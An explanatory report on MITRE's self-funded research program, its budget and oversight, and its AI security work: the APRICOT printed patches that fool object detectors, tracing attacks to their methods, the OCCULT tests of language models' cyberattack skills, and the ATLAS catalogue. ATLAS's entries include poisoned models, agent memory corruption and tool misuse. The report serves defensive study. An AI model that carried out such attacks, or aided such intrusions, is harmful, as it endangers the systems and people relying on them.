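# MITRE's Independent Research and Development Program and AI Assurance

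## Where the money comes from and how projects are chosen

The MITRE Corporation is a private, not-for-profit company that does engineering and research for the United States government. It runs six federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which are organizations that a private body operates for a government agency under a long-term agreement. MITRE does nearly all of its work at the request of sponsors, the agencies that oversee these centers or pay for work at them. But it also spends more than $100 million a year on research it selects itself, through its Independent Research and Development (IR&D) Program.

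By AI assurance, MITRE means finding the risks that come with an AI system, judging how serious they are and keeping them under control for as long as the system exists. The company's work in this area includes ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and an AI Assurance and Discovery Lab. It is hard to establish how much of this work began as internal research, because MITRE does not always say how a project was funded. The program's overall budget and rules are easier to trace.

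### What an FFRDC may and may not do

An FFRDC exists to meet a long-term research need that neither an agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. *FAR Overhaul*, the current rewrite of the federal procurement rules, gives the center special access to government employees and facilities and to government and supplier data, some of it proprietary. In return, the center must work in the public interest, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs to its sponsor. *Class Deviation*, a memo from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), applied these rules to defense contracts from February 1, 2026.

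The center may not use its access to compete with private firms. Each sponsoring agreement lasts at most five years before renewal and must bar the center from competing for federal contracts, except contracts to operate an FFRDC. MITRE's primer *FFRDCs* treats this ban as the feature that most sharply separates the centers from commercial contractors.

The federal ban applies only to the center, so the parent company may do other work, but defense sponsors limit that work. The Department of Defense's *DoD Federally Funded Research and Development Center (FFRDC) Program* (2018), usually cited as Instruction 5000.77, bars a parent company from duplicating its center's core work or taking unfair advantage of information that it has only through the center. The parent also normally may not work for for-profit firms. These limits matter to MITRE because its largest center is the one it runs for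 the defense department, the National Security Engineering Center, which accounted for $1.43 billion of MITRE's $2.41 billion in federal awards spending in 2024.

The ban also shapes the purpose of internal research. A commercial contractor pays for its own research in the hope of selling a product later, but MITRE has to hand its results on, a step usually called transition. In a fact sheet on the program, MITRE (2025) names two routes: transfer to a government agency, or a license to a private company that can turn the result into a product.

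### From contract fee to overhead

MITRE's internal research used to depend on contract fees, which are paid on top of reimbursed costs. The research is now treated as an indirect cost. Indirect costs, such as headquarters staff, serve all of a contractor's contracts, unlike the hours an engineer spends on one radar study. The contractor recovers them by adding a share to every bill.

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives the best account of the switch in *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1995). In fiscal 1994 the Army paid MITRE a fee of $7.6 million, or 4.4 percent of estimated contract costs, and the Air Force paid $10.2 million, or 4.5 percent. About 70 percent of those fees was for independent research, customarily set at 3 percent of estimated costs, which came to $5.2 million from the Army and $7.2 million from the Air Force. From fiscal 1995 both services paid for this research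 through overhead charges instead, much as they did for commercial contractors. This let them cut the fees to 2.3 percent of estimated costs for the Army and 0.9 percent for the Air Force.

Charging research as a reimbursable cost, instead of paying for it from fees, opened the spending to routine audit. MITRE could use a fee at its own discretion once an agency had awarded it. GAO had recommended the change in 1969, and the defense department's own review of fees reached the same conclusion in May 1995.

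GAO's sharpest criticism concerned other uses of the fee. The Defense Contract Audit Agency had reviewed MITRE's fee spending for fiscal 1993 and judged only 11 percent of it to be ordinary and necessary business expense. Its examples included a $37,719 holiday party for company executives and a $5,547 home security system for the company's president. GAO also faulted Army and Air Force contracting officers for not checking whether MITRE's forecasts of fees from other customers were reasonable. In fiscal 1994 MITRE underestimated those fees by about $1.2 million, almost 12 percent, and so collected more in total than the officers had planned for. The two services also treated the same proposed loan differently when they set their fees for fiscal 1995, which is why their rates differed so much.

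The defense department generally agreed with GAO and promised to address inappropriate uses of fee in contract negotiations, but noted that the report identified no improper activity under the contracts and regulations of the time. MITRE accepted the need for clearer guidance but defended its spending as comparable to that of commercial firms and necessary to attract good staff. GAO eventually closed all three of its recommendations as implemented. New guidance required FFRDCs to detail the non-reimbursable costs behind a fee request and ruled out fee for expressly unallowable costs. A senior research official at the department began helping to review how the services controlled fees. The remaining recommendation asked the department only to consider guidance on funding methods, which it did before deciding against it.

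Instruction 5000.77 requires costs that the procurement rules allow to go into direct or indirect charges, and it bars the parent company from listing them again in a fee proposal. The Department of Defense also wants each sponsoring agreement to cover the use of retained earnings (reserves from past years), and it names independent research as a possible use. Some internal research could therefore draw on past surpluses instead of current overhead.

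### What the program costs

MITRE's *Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2024, which Ernst & Young audited, report that internal research cost $110.1 million in 2023 and $112.6 million in 2024. These totals cover salaries, benefits, overhead and administrative costs. MITRE books them under general and administrative costs, and they made up about 60 percent of the $188 million in that category in 2024. The program's cost equaled about 4.6 percent of MITRE's 2024 revenue of $2,470 million. It grew by roughly 2 percent over the year, while revenue grew by 4 percent.

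About 96 percent of that revenue, $2,367 million, came from cost-reimbursable contracts. Customers on such contracts pay MITRE's direct and indirect costs and, in certain cases, a fixed fee. MITRE's operating expenses in 2024 were $2,369 million, made up of $112.6 million for internal research and about $2,256 million for everything else. That is roughly 5 cents of internal research for each dollar of other operating costs, so an agency that paid for $1 million of those other costs would also pay about $50,000 for research it had not ordered.

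That is an illustration, not MITRE's billing rate. MITRE negotiates its rates with a federal contracting office and does not publish how much of the research cost each customer pays. The government can also challenge the charges later. When MITRE issued the 2024 accounts, the Defense Contract Audit Agency had finished its audits of indirect costs only through 2020, and MITRE was holding reserves for possible refunds on the later years. MITRE says past audits have not led to significant disallowed costs.

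The audited $112.6 million is a better measure of the IR&D program than the $76.7 million in expenses that MITRE's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 reports for MITRE Labs, its research and technology division. MITRE describes the smaller figure as covering independent research together with technical expertise, research platforms and partnerships for the six FFRDCs. That figure also can't be the division's full cost. MITRE placed nearly half its workforce in the Labs when it set them up, and it counts more than 4,000 technical staff in the division's innovation centers. Spread over 4,000 people, $76.7 million comes to about $19,000 each. Most of their pay is presumably reported under the far larger expense lines for national security and public sector work.

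The public evidence for 2025 is thinner. ProcurementExpress' *The Mitre Corporation*, a web page that compiles federal audit records, shows MITRE's spending under federal awards rising from $2.19 billion in 2022 to $2.32 billion in 2023 and $2.41 billion in 2024, then falling to $2.27 billion in 2025. Comparing the breakdown in ProcurementExpress' *Audit 398758* with the 2024 accounts indicates that the losses were almost entirely in civilian agencies.

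| Main award lines, $ millions | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense department | 1,236 | 1,300 | +5% |
| Classified special projects | 195 | 197 | +1% |
| Health and Human Services | 249 | 188 | −24% |
| Homeland Security | 223 | 144 | −35% |
| Internal Revenue Service | 192 | 125 | −35% |
| Federal Aviation Administration | 162 | 174 | +7% |
| Veterans Administration | 87 | 67 | −23% |
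| All federal awards | 2,413 | 2,270 | −6% |

The 2025 record has no line for internal research, so the effect of that year's decline in work on the program can only be inferred. MITRE recovers the program's cost through its bills. With less work to bill, it must either spend less on research or add a larger research charge to each dollar of work. Holding the program at $112.6 million would have raised its cost from 4.7 to 5.0 percent of federal awards spending, while keeping the 2024 ratio would have shrunk the program to about $106 million. Both changes are modest, and the shift between customers may matter more. Defense and classified work grew from 59 to 66 percent of the total, so defense sponsors probably paid a larger share of the research cost.

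In the first week of April 2025, MITRE laid off about 700 employees to bring costs into line with its volume of business. It expected to recover the $35.7 million in severance pay through its federal contracts. MITRE did not report how many of the 700 had worked on internal research.

### How MITRE picks projects

Older documents call the program by another name, the MITRE Innovation Program, or MIP. The change seems to date from around 2020 and was not a clean break. A paper by MITRE (2020) on its work with startups has "MIP" in its file name, while the text refers throughout to the "independent research and development program". By the 2025 fact sheet only the newer name remained. (In Instruction 5000.77 the same three letters stand for the Military Intelligence Program, which has nothing to do with MITRE's research.)

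Wright's *Independent R&D in the Public Interest Drives National-Scale Innovation* gives the fullest description of how projects start. The article, on MITRE's website, is undated but appears to be from 2020 or 2021. Employees in any discipline and at varying levels of experience may propose ideas and compete for internal funding. Most researchers then assemble a team from across the company. MITRE was investing in more than 200 projects a year at the time. Jay Schnitzer, then its chief technology and medical officer, said the aim was to get ahead of problems that would reach sponsors in two to ten years. Matthijs Broer, who directed the program, said the research often went to subjects that were critical to sponsors but that nobody else was covering.

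Wright's examples include the Nudge Lab, where MITRE social scientists tested small prompts that change people's behavior. She credits the lab with better taxpayer compliance, faster hospital discharges and a higher response to a product recall. This work is far from radar or cybersecurity, which suggests how broad the program is.

Wright wrote her article for MITRE, and it describes the program's design better than its practice. She gives no scoring criteria, no success rate for proposals and no account of who makes the final choice. If MITRE still ran the 200 projects she counted in 2024, the average cost was roughly $560,000, including overhead. Individual projects must differ widely from that average, because the program also includes a few long and expensive projects that MITRE calls moonshots. MITRE's *Independent Research*, the program's current web page, lists moonshots in cancer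 care, quantum computing on a chip and synthetic biology, but none in AI assurance.

Once projects are under way, a Science and Technology Advisory Committee reviews the program's progress and outcome. MITRE mentions the committee in one sentence of its accounts of the program, and does not name the members or say whether the committee can stop a project.

Ideas and partners also come from outside the company. A MITRE team called Bridging Innovation looks for startups whose technology might serve a sponsor, lists them on an internal website and puts researchers in touch with them. In one case MITRE describes, the team rented space at MassChallenge, a Boston program for young companies, next to an orthodontics startup that 3D-printed braces. Team member Jamie Hill thought the same printing method might suit colleagues who were designing sonar transducers, which send and receive sound under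 water. The startup let MITRE join its next meeting with the printer's European manufacturer, and the research partnership that followed was in its third year in 2020. When a startup's technology is too immature for a sponsor, MITRE may set up a joint research project or mentor the company and watch how it develops.

### How independent the research is

Department of Defense Instruction 5000.77 is the main statement of what a defense sponsor may expect from research it did not order. The department defines FFRDC independent research as inquiry into topics of actual or potential interest to the department, done "with the cognizance but not the explicit direction of the primary sponsor". The research is meant to maintain the center's skills and prepare it for future needs. The sponsoring agreement must allow such research, and the primary sponsor must stay informed about the work and assess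 whether the department could adopt it for its own use. For MITRE's defense center, the primary sponsor is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

The instruction dates from January 2018 and was last amended in December 2019, with administrative changes. It is still in force. *DoW Issuances*, an official Department of War list, has entries as recent as August 2026 and shows no newer version.

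The instruction binds only defense sponsors, while MITRE's program serves all six centers and the company as a whole. The department also states in the glossary that FFRDC independent research is not "Independent Research and Development" as the federal cost rules define that term for contractors. MITRE uses almost the same words for its own program, so it is unclear whether every IR&D project counts as FFRDC independent research under the instruction. The duty to monitor and assess clearly applies to the defense center's research, but it may not apply to the rest.

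"Independent" describes who chooses the work. MITRE's staff propose the projects, and MITRE funds them without a sponsor's order. Taxpayers still bear most of the program's cost through indirect charges on MITRE's other work, because 96 percent of its revenue comes from cost-reimbursable contracts, nearly all of them federal. MITRE does decide how to spend the money, but calling the research its own investment is somewhat misleading about who pays. Its choice of subjects is also limited, since it looks for problems that its sponsors will face and needs somebody outside the company to take up the results.

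A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that sponsors tend to fund work on problems they already have, so a center that did only the work its sponsors requested would have trouble preparing for later problems. The drawbacks are that agencies pay for research they did not select and the public sees very little of how MITRE divides the money.

MITRE does not publish how much of its IR&D budget goes to AI, or how much of that goes to AI assurance. In its fact sheet MITRE puts AI first among the program's research areas, and on its current web page it describes itself as "doubling down on AI expertise", but neither page includes an amount. The audited accounts give only a single total for all internal research. The fact sheet also mentions a large Nvidia computing cluster that MITRE acquired for government missions, but not its price or which budget paid for it.

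## Early research on attacks on machine learning and on autonomous systems

By 2019, MITRE staff were publishing research on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defenses against them. One team photographed printed patterns that make image-recognition software report objects that are not there. Later teams tried to trace attacks to the methods used to create them and to measure how much language models could help a hacker. This research fits the IR&D program's purpose of anticipating sponsors' problems, but public evidence does not show that the program, or MIP before it, paid for any of it.

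### What the funding credits show

Some MITRE papers credit internal funding. *Enabling Telecommunication Relay Service Research with ACE Omni Platform* (2026), which is unrelated to AI assurance, credits both a Federal Communications Commission contract and MITRE's "Research Enablement and Augmentation Program". One project can therefore combine a sponsor's money with MITRE's own. The credit does not show how this program relates to the IR&D program.

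In *Odyssey*, Winder, Jubinski and colleagues (2021) wrote a guide to machine-learning security for readers who know little about the subject. They sort attacks by their consequences and by when they occur in a system's life. For example, poisoning corrupts the data a system learns from, while evasion misleads a finished system with crafted inputs. According to the guide's acknowledgements, MITRE produced it with "contract funds", so it is not an IR&D project.

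A paper's subject and the people involved in it are weak evidence of who funded it. Winder and colleagues thank Mikel Rodriguez, a MITRE researcher. He also advised the team behind the printed patterns and co-wrote the study on tracing attacks, but neither of those two papers names a funder.

### APRICOT: printed patches that fool object detectors

An object detector draws boxes on an image and gives each one a label, such as "person", and a confidence score. It has learned which visual patterns tend to go with each label, and it can respond to those patterns even when the object is absent. An attacker can exploit this by using software to adjust the colors of a patch, step by step, until a detector reports a chosen object wherever the patch appears.

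An adversarial patch that works on a screen often fails once someone prints it and photographs it from an odd angle. Designers therefore optimize the patch across many simulated sizes, rotations and backgrounds, a method called Expectation over Transformation. The printed patch is usually garish because it has to be conspicuous to work when photographed, whereas attacks on digital files can be invisible to the eye.

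In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) wanted to know how well such patches work in ordinary surroundings and whether being conspicuous makes them easy to detect. They gave the example of a self-driving car that mistakes a patch on the road for another car and brakes or swerves for no reason a bystander could see.

The team made 60 patches, one for each combination of ten target objects, two shapes and three widely used detectors. Twenty volunteers took 1,011 pictures of the patches in public places with their phones in the summer of 2019. The researchers counted a success when a detector reported, with more than 30 percent confidence, a false object that overlapped the patch. They ran the same test on images with the patches inserted digitally. The results below pool all 60 patches, including those designed for a detector other than the one being tested.

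| Detector | Any false object, digital | Any false object, photographed | Intended object, digital | Intended object, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 77% | 38% | 24% | 11% |
| SSD | 65% | 17% | 9% | 2% |
| RetinaNet | 76% | 31% | 27% | 4% |

Photographed patches often caused a detector to make errors but seldom caused it to report the object the designer had chosen. Many of the errors reflected the patch's shape and bright colors. The detector often mislabeled both round and square patches as kites.

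Patch size partly explains why the patches did worse in photographs than in digital tests. The patch filled less than a tenth of the picture in 94 percent of the photographs, but in only about a third of the digital tests. When the team tested Faster R-CNN patches this small on the detector they were built for, it reported the intended object in 15 percent of photographs and 7 percent of digital images. The rate for any false object still fell by about half, from 80 percent in digital images to 41 percent in photographs. Real conditions did weaken the patches, but the figures for all sizes combined may exaggerate how much they reduce the success of targeted attacks at close range.

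Braunegg and colleagues trained a detector to find the patches, using ordinary images with patches pasted in. It found the photographed patches with an average precision of 0.94, where 1 is perfect. But a detector trained on patches of random noise scored almost the same, which suggests that both had mainly learned to detect bright, textured shapes. Their most confident false alarms were mostly colorful, textured objects. An attacker could probably evade detection with a duller patch.

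Defenses that needed no examples of attacks gave mixed results. One switched off parts of the network at random and checked whether the detector's label changed, which separated false detections from ordinary ones fairly well. Another flagged image regions that a second network reconstructed poorly, which also worked but flagged foliage as well. The researchers offered all of these as baselines and warned that even a small error rate could be catastrophic in industry.

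#### DARPA's use of the dataset

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, adopted APRICOT. DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) program developed defenses against attacks on machine learning and ways to test those defenses. DARPA (2021) announced a public collection of GARD resources, including APRICOT, in December 2021. The main item was Armory, a testbed where researchers can run a defense against known attacks. MITRE built the collection with Two Six Technologies, IBM, the University of Chicago and Google Research. Armory drew heavily on MITRE's datasets and scenarios.

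APRICOT may have begun as internal MITRE research that later passed to a defense agency. DARPA may instead have paid for it from the beginning, since MITRE was a GARD participant and DARPA's announcement describes the released datasets as "developed on GARD program". Or MITRE may have started the dataset with other money and extended it under GARD. This would fit DARPA's mention of a feature for projecting objects in 3D, whereas the 2019 paper describes only flat photographs with a box marked around each patch. MITRE's web page for the project, *APRICOT*, offers the data for download without naming a funder.

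Researchers outside MITRE also built on the dataset. *Segment and Complete* (2021) used it to test a new defense and added outlines that mark exactly which pixels belong to each patch, which help researchers remove patches as well as locate them. The three detectors in the original study date from 2017 or earlier, so the study's success rates are now a historical baseline. The photographs are still useful for testing newer detectors and defenses.

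### Tracing an attack to its method

Security analysts often identify hackers by the tools they leave behind. In *Adversarial Attack Attribution*, Dotter, Xie and colleagues (2021) asked whether attacks on machine learning can be attributed in a similar way. They used digital attacks, in which software slightly changes an image so that a classifier mislabels it.

The team used three published algorithms to attack three neural networks with altered images from two standard collections, one of small color photographs and one of handwritten digits. The researchers kept only the sets of altered images that fooled their targets, then trained a separate network to identify which algorithm had altered an image. This network was right 50 to 78 percent of the time on the photographs and 66 to 100 percent on the digits, compared with a third of the time for guessing. Its accuracy depended on the network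 under attack and on how the attack limited its changes.

It could also identify which of the three networks the attacker had used to prepare the image, with 50 to 83 percent accuracy on the photographs and at least 84 percent on the digits. It was less reliable at identifying the attack's exact settings. For one algorithm, its accuracy on photographs was 32 to 33 percent, no better than chance.

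These results support a narrow claim because the network could only label an image with an attack from its training data, had no "unknown" option, and received only images already identified as attacks. It may also have told attacks apart by how much they changed the image rather than by any subtler signature. Dotter and colleagues tried to check this by comparing attacks of similar strength, but the groups were too uneven to support a conclusion. They also expected the method to fail against an attacker who combined several networks.

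DARPA had recently started a program with a similar aim, called Reverse Engineering of Deceptions. Dotter and colleagues cite it as a sign of interest in the problem. Their citation is not evidence that DARPA paid for their study or used its results.

### OCCULT: testing language models for cyberattack skills

Marissa Dotter, lead author of the attribution study, later worked on threats in which attackers use AI as a tool instead of targeting it. *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) sets out a framework for measuring how much a language model could contribute to a real cyberattack. Most existing tests scored models on isolated puzzles, often taken from hacking competitions, so defenders could learn little from the scores about how much a model would help an attacker.

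OCCULT describes each test along three dimensions: the area of skill, the use case and the reasoning power required (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2024, *What Lies Beneath the Surface*, slides for the Black Hat security conference). The use case matters because a model that suggests steps for a person to carry out poses a different risk from one that runs the whole attack.

The team built three trial benchmarks, one of which is a multiple-choice exam on attackers' methods. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, was the first model to answer more than 90 percent of the team's multiple-choice questions correctly. In other tests, models acted as attackers inside CyberLayer, MITRE's simulation of a computer network, and the Llama and Mixtral models did markedly better than earlier ones.

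The exam tests a model's knowledge, which is weaker evidence of danger than what the model can do. CyberLayer is closer to practice because it returns the output a real terminal would give and lets the researchers see what step a model takes next. The team also wants to measure how visible a model's actions would be to a defender, which a pass-or-fail puzzle can't do.

Some of the team's concerns soon proved justified. In July 2025, Ukraine's national cyber response team reported malware, called LameHug, that used a language model to write its commands during an attack. Gianpaolo Russo, one of OCCULT's developers, called the operation "fairly primitive" because people had scripted all of its control. His team had already built a nearly identical prototype in its lab.

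*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, found that AI as of April 2026 had made attack skills far more widely available, even to people without expertise, than the language models of 2025 had. An earlier RAND study had found no statistically significant benefit from AI help. OCCULT's first scores, from 2025, are therefore a poor guide to current risk, though its argument for realistic tests has held up well.

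OCCULT also has the closest documented link to MITRE's internal research. The project began in spring 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*, an article based on an interview with Dotter and Russo, describes OCCULT as building on a decade of the company's internal research and development in autonomous cyber operations. The article doesn't name the earlier projects or establish who paid for OCCULT itself.

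Evidence that OCCULT is used outside MITRE is modest. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the framework, and *CritBench* (2026), a test of language models in the control systems of electrical substations, cites it. Neither shows that a sponsor has adopted it. The developers hoped to share their tools and were considering a community or center for evaluating AI agents' cyber abilities.

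### Human-machine teaming and autonomy

MITRE has long worked on how people and autonomous systems cooperate. McDermott, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance*, argued that the military was buying automated systems without systematically applying what researchers knew about how people use them. McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, turned that research into a method for consulting users and a set of requirements that developers can adapt to their projects. The guide is a design aid, so it has no test scores to compare with those of APRICOT or OCCULT.

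Each publication has a co-author from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which suggests that a sponsor was closely involved but doesn't show who funded the work. It is also unclear who funds MITRE's Human-Machine Social Systems Lab, where researchers study whether social cues can help people trust and coordinate with autonomous systems.

In comments on the 2023 federal cybersecurity research plan, MITRE listed "trustworthy autonomy" among the subjects of its independent research program. The program therefore covers the field, but that general statement does not link it to the teaming guide, the lab or any other named autonomy project.

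## From the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix to ATLAS

Studies such as APRICOT taught specialists how to attack machine learning (ML), but security teams still had no shared way to describe the attacks. In October 2020, MITRE, Microsoft and 11 other organizations released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a public table of attack methods. MITRE and its partners renamed it ATLAS in 2021 and have expanded it since. Companies have helped pay for that expansion since 2024, but it is uncertain who paid for the original table.

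### The 2020 matrix

Before the release, Microsoft surveyed 28 businesses, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Security analysts generally considered the risk futuristic. Yet Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) reported a notable increase in attacks on commercial systems over four years. The sample was small and Microsoft sells security software, so the survey is only a rough guide to how unprepared businesses were.

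Mikel Rodriguez, who had advised the APRICOT team, directed MITRE's AI and Autonomy Innovation Center at the time. In an interview that MITRE published with the release, he compared AI to the internet of the late 1980s, when engineers concentrated on making the network work and neglected security. He expected a common language for vulnerabilities to help organizations work together. Charles Clancy, the head of MITRE Labs, argued that companies would share data on real attacks only through a neutral party they trusted to protect it. He also said people often overstated the risks of AI.

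The original project page, MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix*, credits four MITRE employees: Rodriguez, Christina Liaghati, Keith Manville and Michael Krumdick. It also credits 20 people from Microsoft, including Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who was a contact for the project along with Rodriguez. The other partners were Bosch, IBM, Nvidia, Airbus, Deep Instinct, Two Six Labs, PricewaterhouseCoopers, the University of Toronto, Cardiff University, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning.

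Microsoft helped shape both the format and the content of the matrix. It considered attacks on machine learning a job for ordinary security analysts, so the partners used a layout that analysts already knew. Microsoft and MITRE also checked that the first attacks in the matrix worked against systems in commercial use. Microsoft's experience suggested that attackers who steal a model often use it to find ways to fool the original. It had also found that attackers combine attacks on the model with familiar methods such as phishing.

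Version 2.0 followed in spring 2021 under the name ATLAS, with new contributors including Citadel AI, McAfee and Palo Alto Networks. Eidson reports in *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*, an article on MITRE's website, that Liaghati said the project needed a stronger name to encourage adoption.

### A structure borrowed from ATT&CK

The familiar layout came from ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of how attackers behave in conventional computer systems. ATT&CK is much larger than ATLAS. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for business networks alone in the October 2026 release.

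Both catalogues are matrices. Each column is a tactic, a goal of the attacker such as getting into a system or stealing data. The cells below it are techniques for achieving that goal, some of which are divided into sub-techniques. ATLAS also lists mitigations, which are measures that can stop a technique from working, and case studies, which break an attack down into the techniques involved.

ATLAS takes 14 of its 16 tactics from ATT&CK, as CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide for security analysts, explains. The other two are specific to AI:

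- **AI Model Access** covers how closely an attacker can reach the model. Some attackers can only send queries to a public service, while others hold a full copy of the model.
- **AI Attack Staging** covers preparations aimed at the model, such as altering an image or training a substitute model for practice. The APRICOT team's work on its patches would belong here.

Attacks on AI systems often include conventional steps, such as misusing passwords. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) therefore recommends using both catalogues in test exercises, with ATLAS for the steps that exploit the AI and ATT&CK for the conventional ones.

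### A case study: fraud against a tax system

In a slide presentation, Liaghati and Baker (2024) summarize an ATLAS case study in which two people in China deceived a face-identification system and stole $77 million from the Shanghai tax authority. The fraud roughly matches the matrix as follows.

| Tactic | Step in the fraud |
|---|---|
| Resource Development | The pair acquired equipment and other people's photographs |
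| AI Attack Staging | They turned the photographs into fake videos |
| AI Model Access | They reached the model through the service's own identity check |
| Initial Access | The model accepted the videos, which gave them accounts on the tax system |
| Impact | They sent invoices through a shell company and took the money |

Breaking the fraud into steps shows defenders that they had more than one chance to stop it. A better identity check might have kept the pair out of the tax system. Limits on invoices from new accounts might have reduced the loss after the model failed, without any change to the AI.

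### How the catalogue has grown

MITRE's changelog begins with version 2.0.0, so it has no count for the 2020 matrix. The best official starting point is the June 2021 entry, which lists 30 techniques and 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021). MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives the figures for September 2025. The data file for the May 27, 2026 release lists 16 tactics and 101 techniques (MITRE, 2026), and the remaining figures come from secondary pages.

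| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 (2.0.0) | 16 | 30 | 17 | none listed | 13 |
| September 2025 (5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| May 2026 (2026.05) | 16 | 101 | about 69 | 35 | 57 |

The number of techniques more than tripled in five years and the number of case studies more than quadrupled, while the number of tactics barely changed. This growth reflects both attackers' activity and MITRE's efforts to collect attacks, so it does not measure how quickly attacks are increasing.

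Secondary sources often give different technique totals because they count different things. EC-Council, a cybersecurity training organization, lists 170 techniques in ATLAS, apparently by including sub-techniques. ThreatConnect's *CAL Release Notes* list 97 because they describe an earlier version, 5.5.0. MITRE now issues updates monthly, so the catalogue has probably grown since May 2026.

Much of the added material covers new kinds of AI product. In November 2023, MITRE (2023) and Microsoft added attacks on large language models, drawing on incidents that users or researchers had discovered that year. One was a flaw in ChatGPT plugins that could expose a user's conversation history. In another, called PoisonGPT, researchers altered a language model to give false facts and uploaded it to a public site to show how such a model could spread.

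The September 2025 release added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, mostly concerning AI agents, which can use tools and take actions for a user. MITRE developed the agent techniques with the security company Zenity. They include corrupting an agent's memory and misusing its tools to extract data.

### Who paid for ATLAS

Neither MITRE nor Microsoft named a funder when they announced the 2020 matrix, so any link to MIP, as MITRE then called the IR&D program, is an inference. The project did suit the program, since it addressed a problem that many sponsors would face and led to a free public resource. Rodriguez also ran a research center, and VentureBeat's *Microsoft and MITRE release framework to help fend off adversarial AI attacks* describes him as overseeing MITRE's "decision science research programs", without identifying who funded them.

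Sponsors could also have paid for part of MITRE's work. IBM and Two Six, two of the partners on the matrix, also worked with MITRE on DARPA's GARD program. The partners presumably paid their own employees, so any internal MITRE funds would have covered only part of the total effort. The announcements of version 2.0 and the 2023 update credit many collaborators but no funder.

The earliest evidence of outside funding comes from Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense created in 2024 to expand ATLAS. The center's members are non-governmental organizations, mostly companies, that conduct joint research on cyber defense. The center's project page, *Secure AI*, has the heading "Funding Research Participants". Its page for the first phase, *Secure AI v1.0*, has the same heading and a separate one for non-profit participants. Neither page lists the amounts paid.

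The first phase ended with a release on October 2, 2024. It added case studies such as ShadowRay, a campaign against computers running AI workloads, and a system for sharing reports of incidents. The results of the second phase appeared in May 2026. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, thank 16 organizations for their contributions:

- **Banks:** Citigroup, JPMorganChase, Lloyds Banking Group, National Australia Bank and Standard Chartered
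- **Technology, security and consulting companies:** AttackIQ, Booz Allen Hamilton, CrowdStrike, Ensign InfoSecurity, Fortinet, Fujitsu, Microsoft and Sopra Steria
- **Other companies:** HCA Healthcare, Siemens and Verizon Business

The list, together with the center's heading for funding participants, is good evidence that industry helped fund the project. It does not prove that any particular company on it paid, because "contributions" could mean money, staff time or information.

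Secure AI contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies, according to Cunningham and Dotter. That is comparable to most of what ATLAS gained between September 2025 and May 2026, although the second phase may have begun earlier. The project also helped build a searchable map of the catalogue and a process for analyzing major incidents quickly. The center describes Secure AI as a collaboration with ATLAS, which implies that ATLAS has other staff and costs. It is unclear whether internal research money, sponsors or both pay for them.

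### Who uses it

The clearest evidence of use comes from companies. ThreatConnect includes ATLAS in a product that analyzes reports about cyberattacks. Siva Kumar told Eidson that Microsoft had automated parts of the framework to assess its own critical AI systems. The consultancy Thoughtworks, which had no apparent part in creating ATLAS, judged it useful for identifying threats to a planned system. But Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) rates it "Assess", meaning worth exploring, which is weaker than a recommendation to adopt it.

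Security teams can also use ATLAS to rehearse attacks. In early 2023 MITRE released two additions to Caldera, its software for imitating attackers, that put some ATLAS techniques into practice. Secure AI later developed exercises in which testers try to manipulate an organization's chatbot.

MITRE counted well over 100 collaborating organizations in 2023, and Liaghati and Baker reported more than 150 "engaged" with ATLAS a year later. MITRE's totals are harder to interpret because an organization could be engaged without using the catalogue in its daily work.

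There is less evidence that governments use ATLAS. MITRE started a NATO team in March 2023 to study threats to AI systems (MITRE, 2023), and a longer-term NATO task group followed in May 2024. Its plans included using ATLAS, sharing information on threats and developing red-team exercises. MITRE's best examples of adoption by US agencies are of ATT&CK, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency promotes and the FBI uses in public warnings, but these examples don't show that either agency uses ATLAS.

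ATLAS is one of several vocabularies in use for classifying attacks on AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops US technical standards, maintains its own, and in November 2026 it published a new draft focused on AI agents (NIST, 2026). *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, compares its own categories with both NIST's and MITRE's.

### Criticisms and replies

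The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) argues that a catalogue of documented attacks will always lag behind new threats, and it finds gaps in ATLAS's coverage of harmful content, attacks that combine text with other media, and multi-agent systems. In 2020, Rodriguez had defended the reliance on known attacks, arguing that analysts who tried to imagine every possible threat would "never get anywhere". His argument explains why ATLAS has gaps, but defenders still need another way to anticipate new attacks. Secure AI has since expanded ATLAS's coverage of agents.

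Researchers already knew about some of the missing attacks. In June 2025, *Securing AI Systems* identified five types that ATLAS lacked, including inferring people's private attributes from a model and corrupting a model by disturbing the computer's memory chips.

The attacks documented in ATLAS also vary in how much evidence they provide of real danger. ShadowRay was a criminal campaign with an estimated impact of more than $1 billion, whereas the Morris II worm, which spread through AI email assistants, was a researchers' demonstration. A defender who treated every entry as an attack already in use would overestimate the immediate threat.

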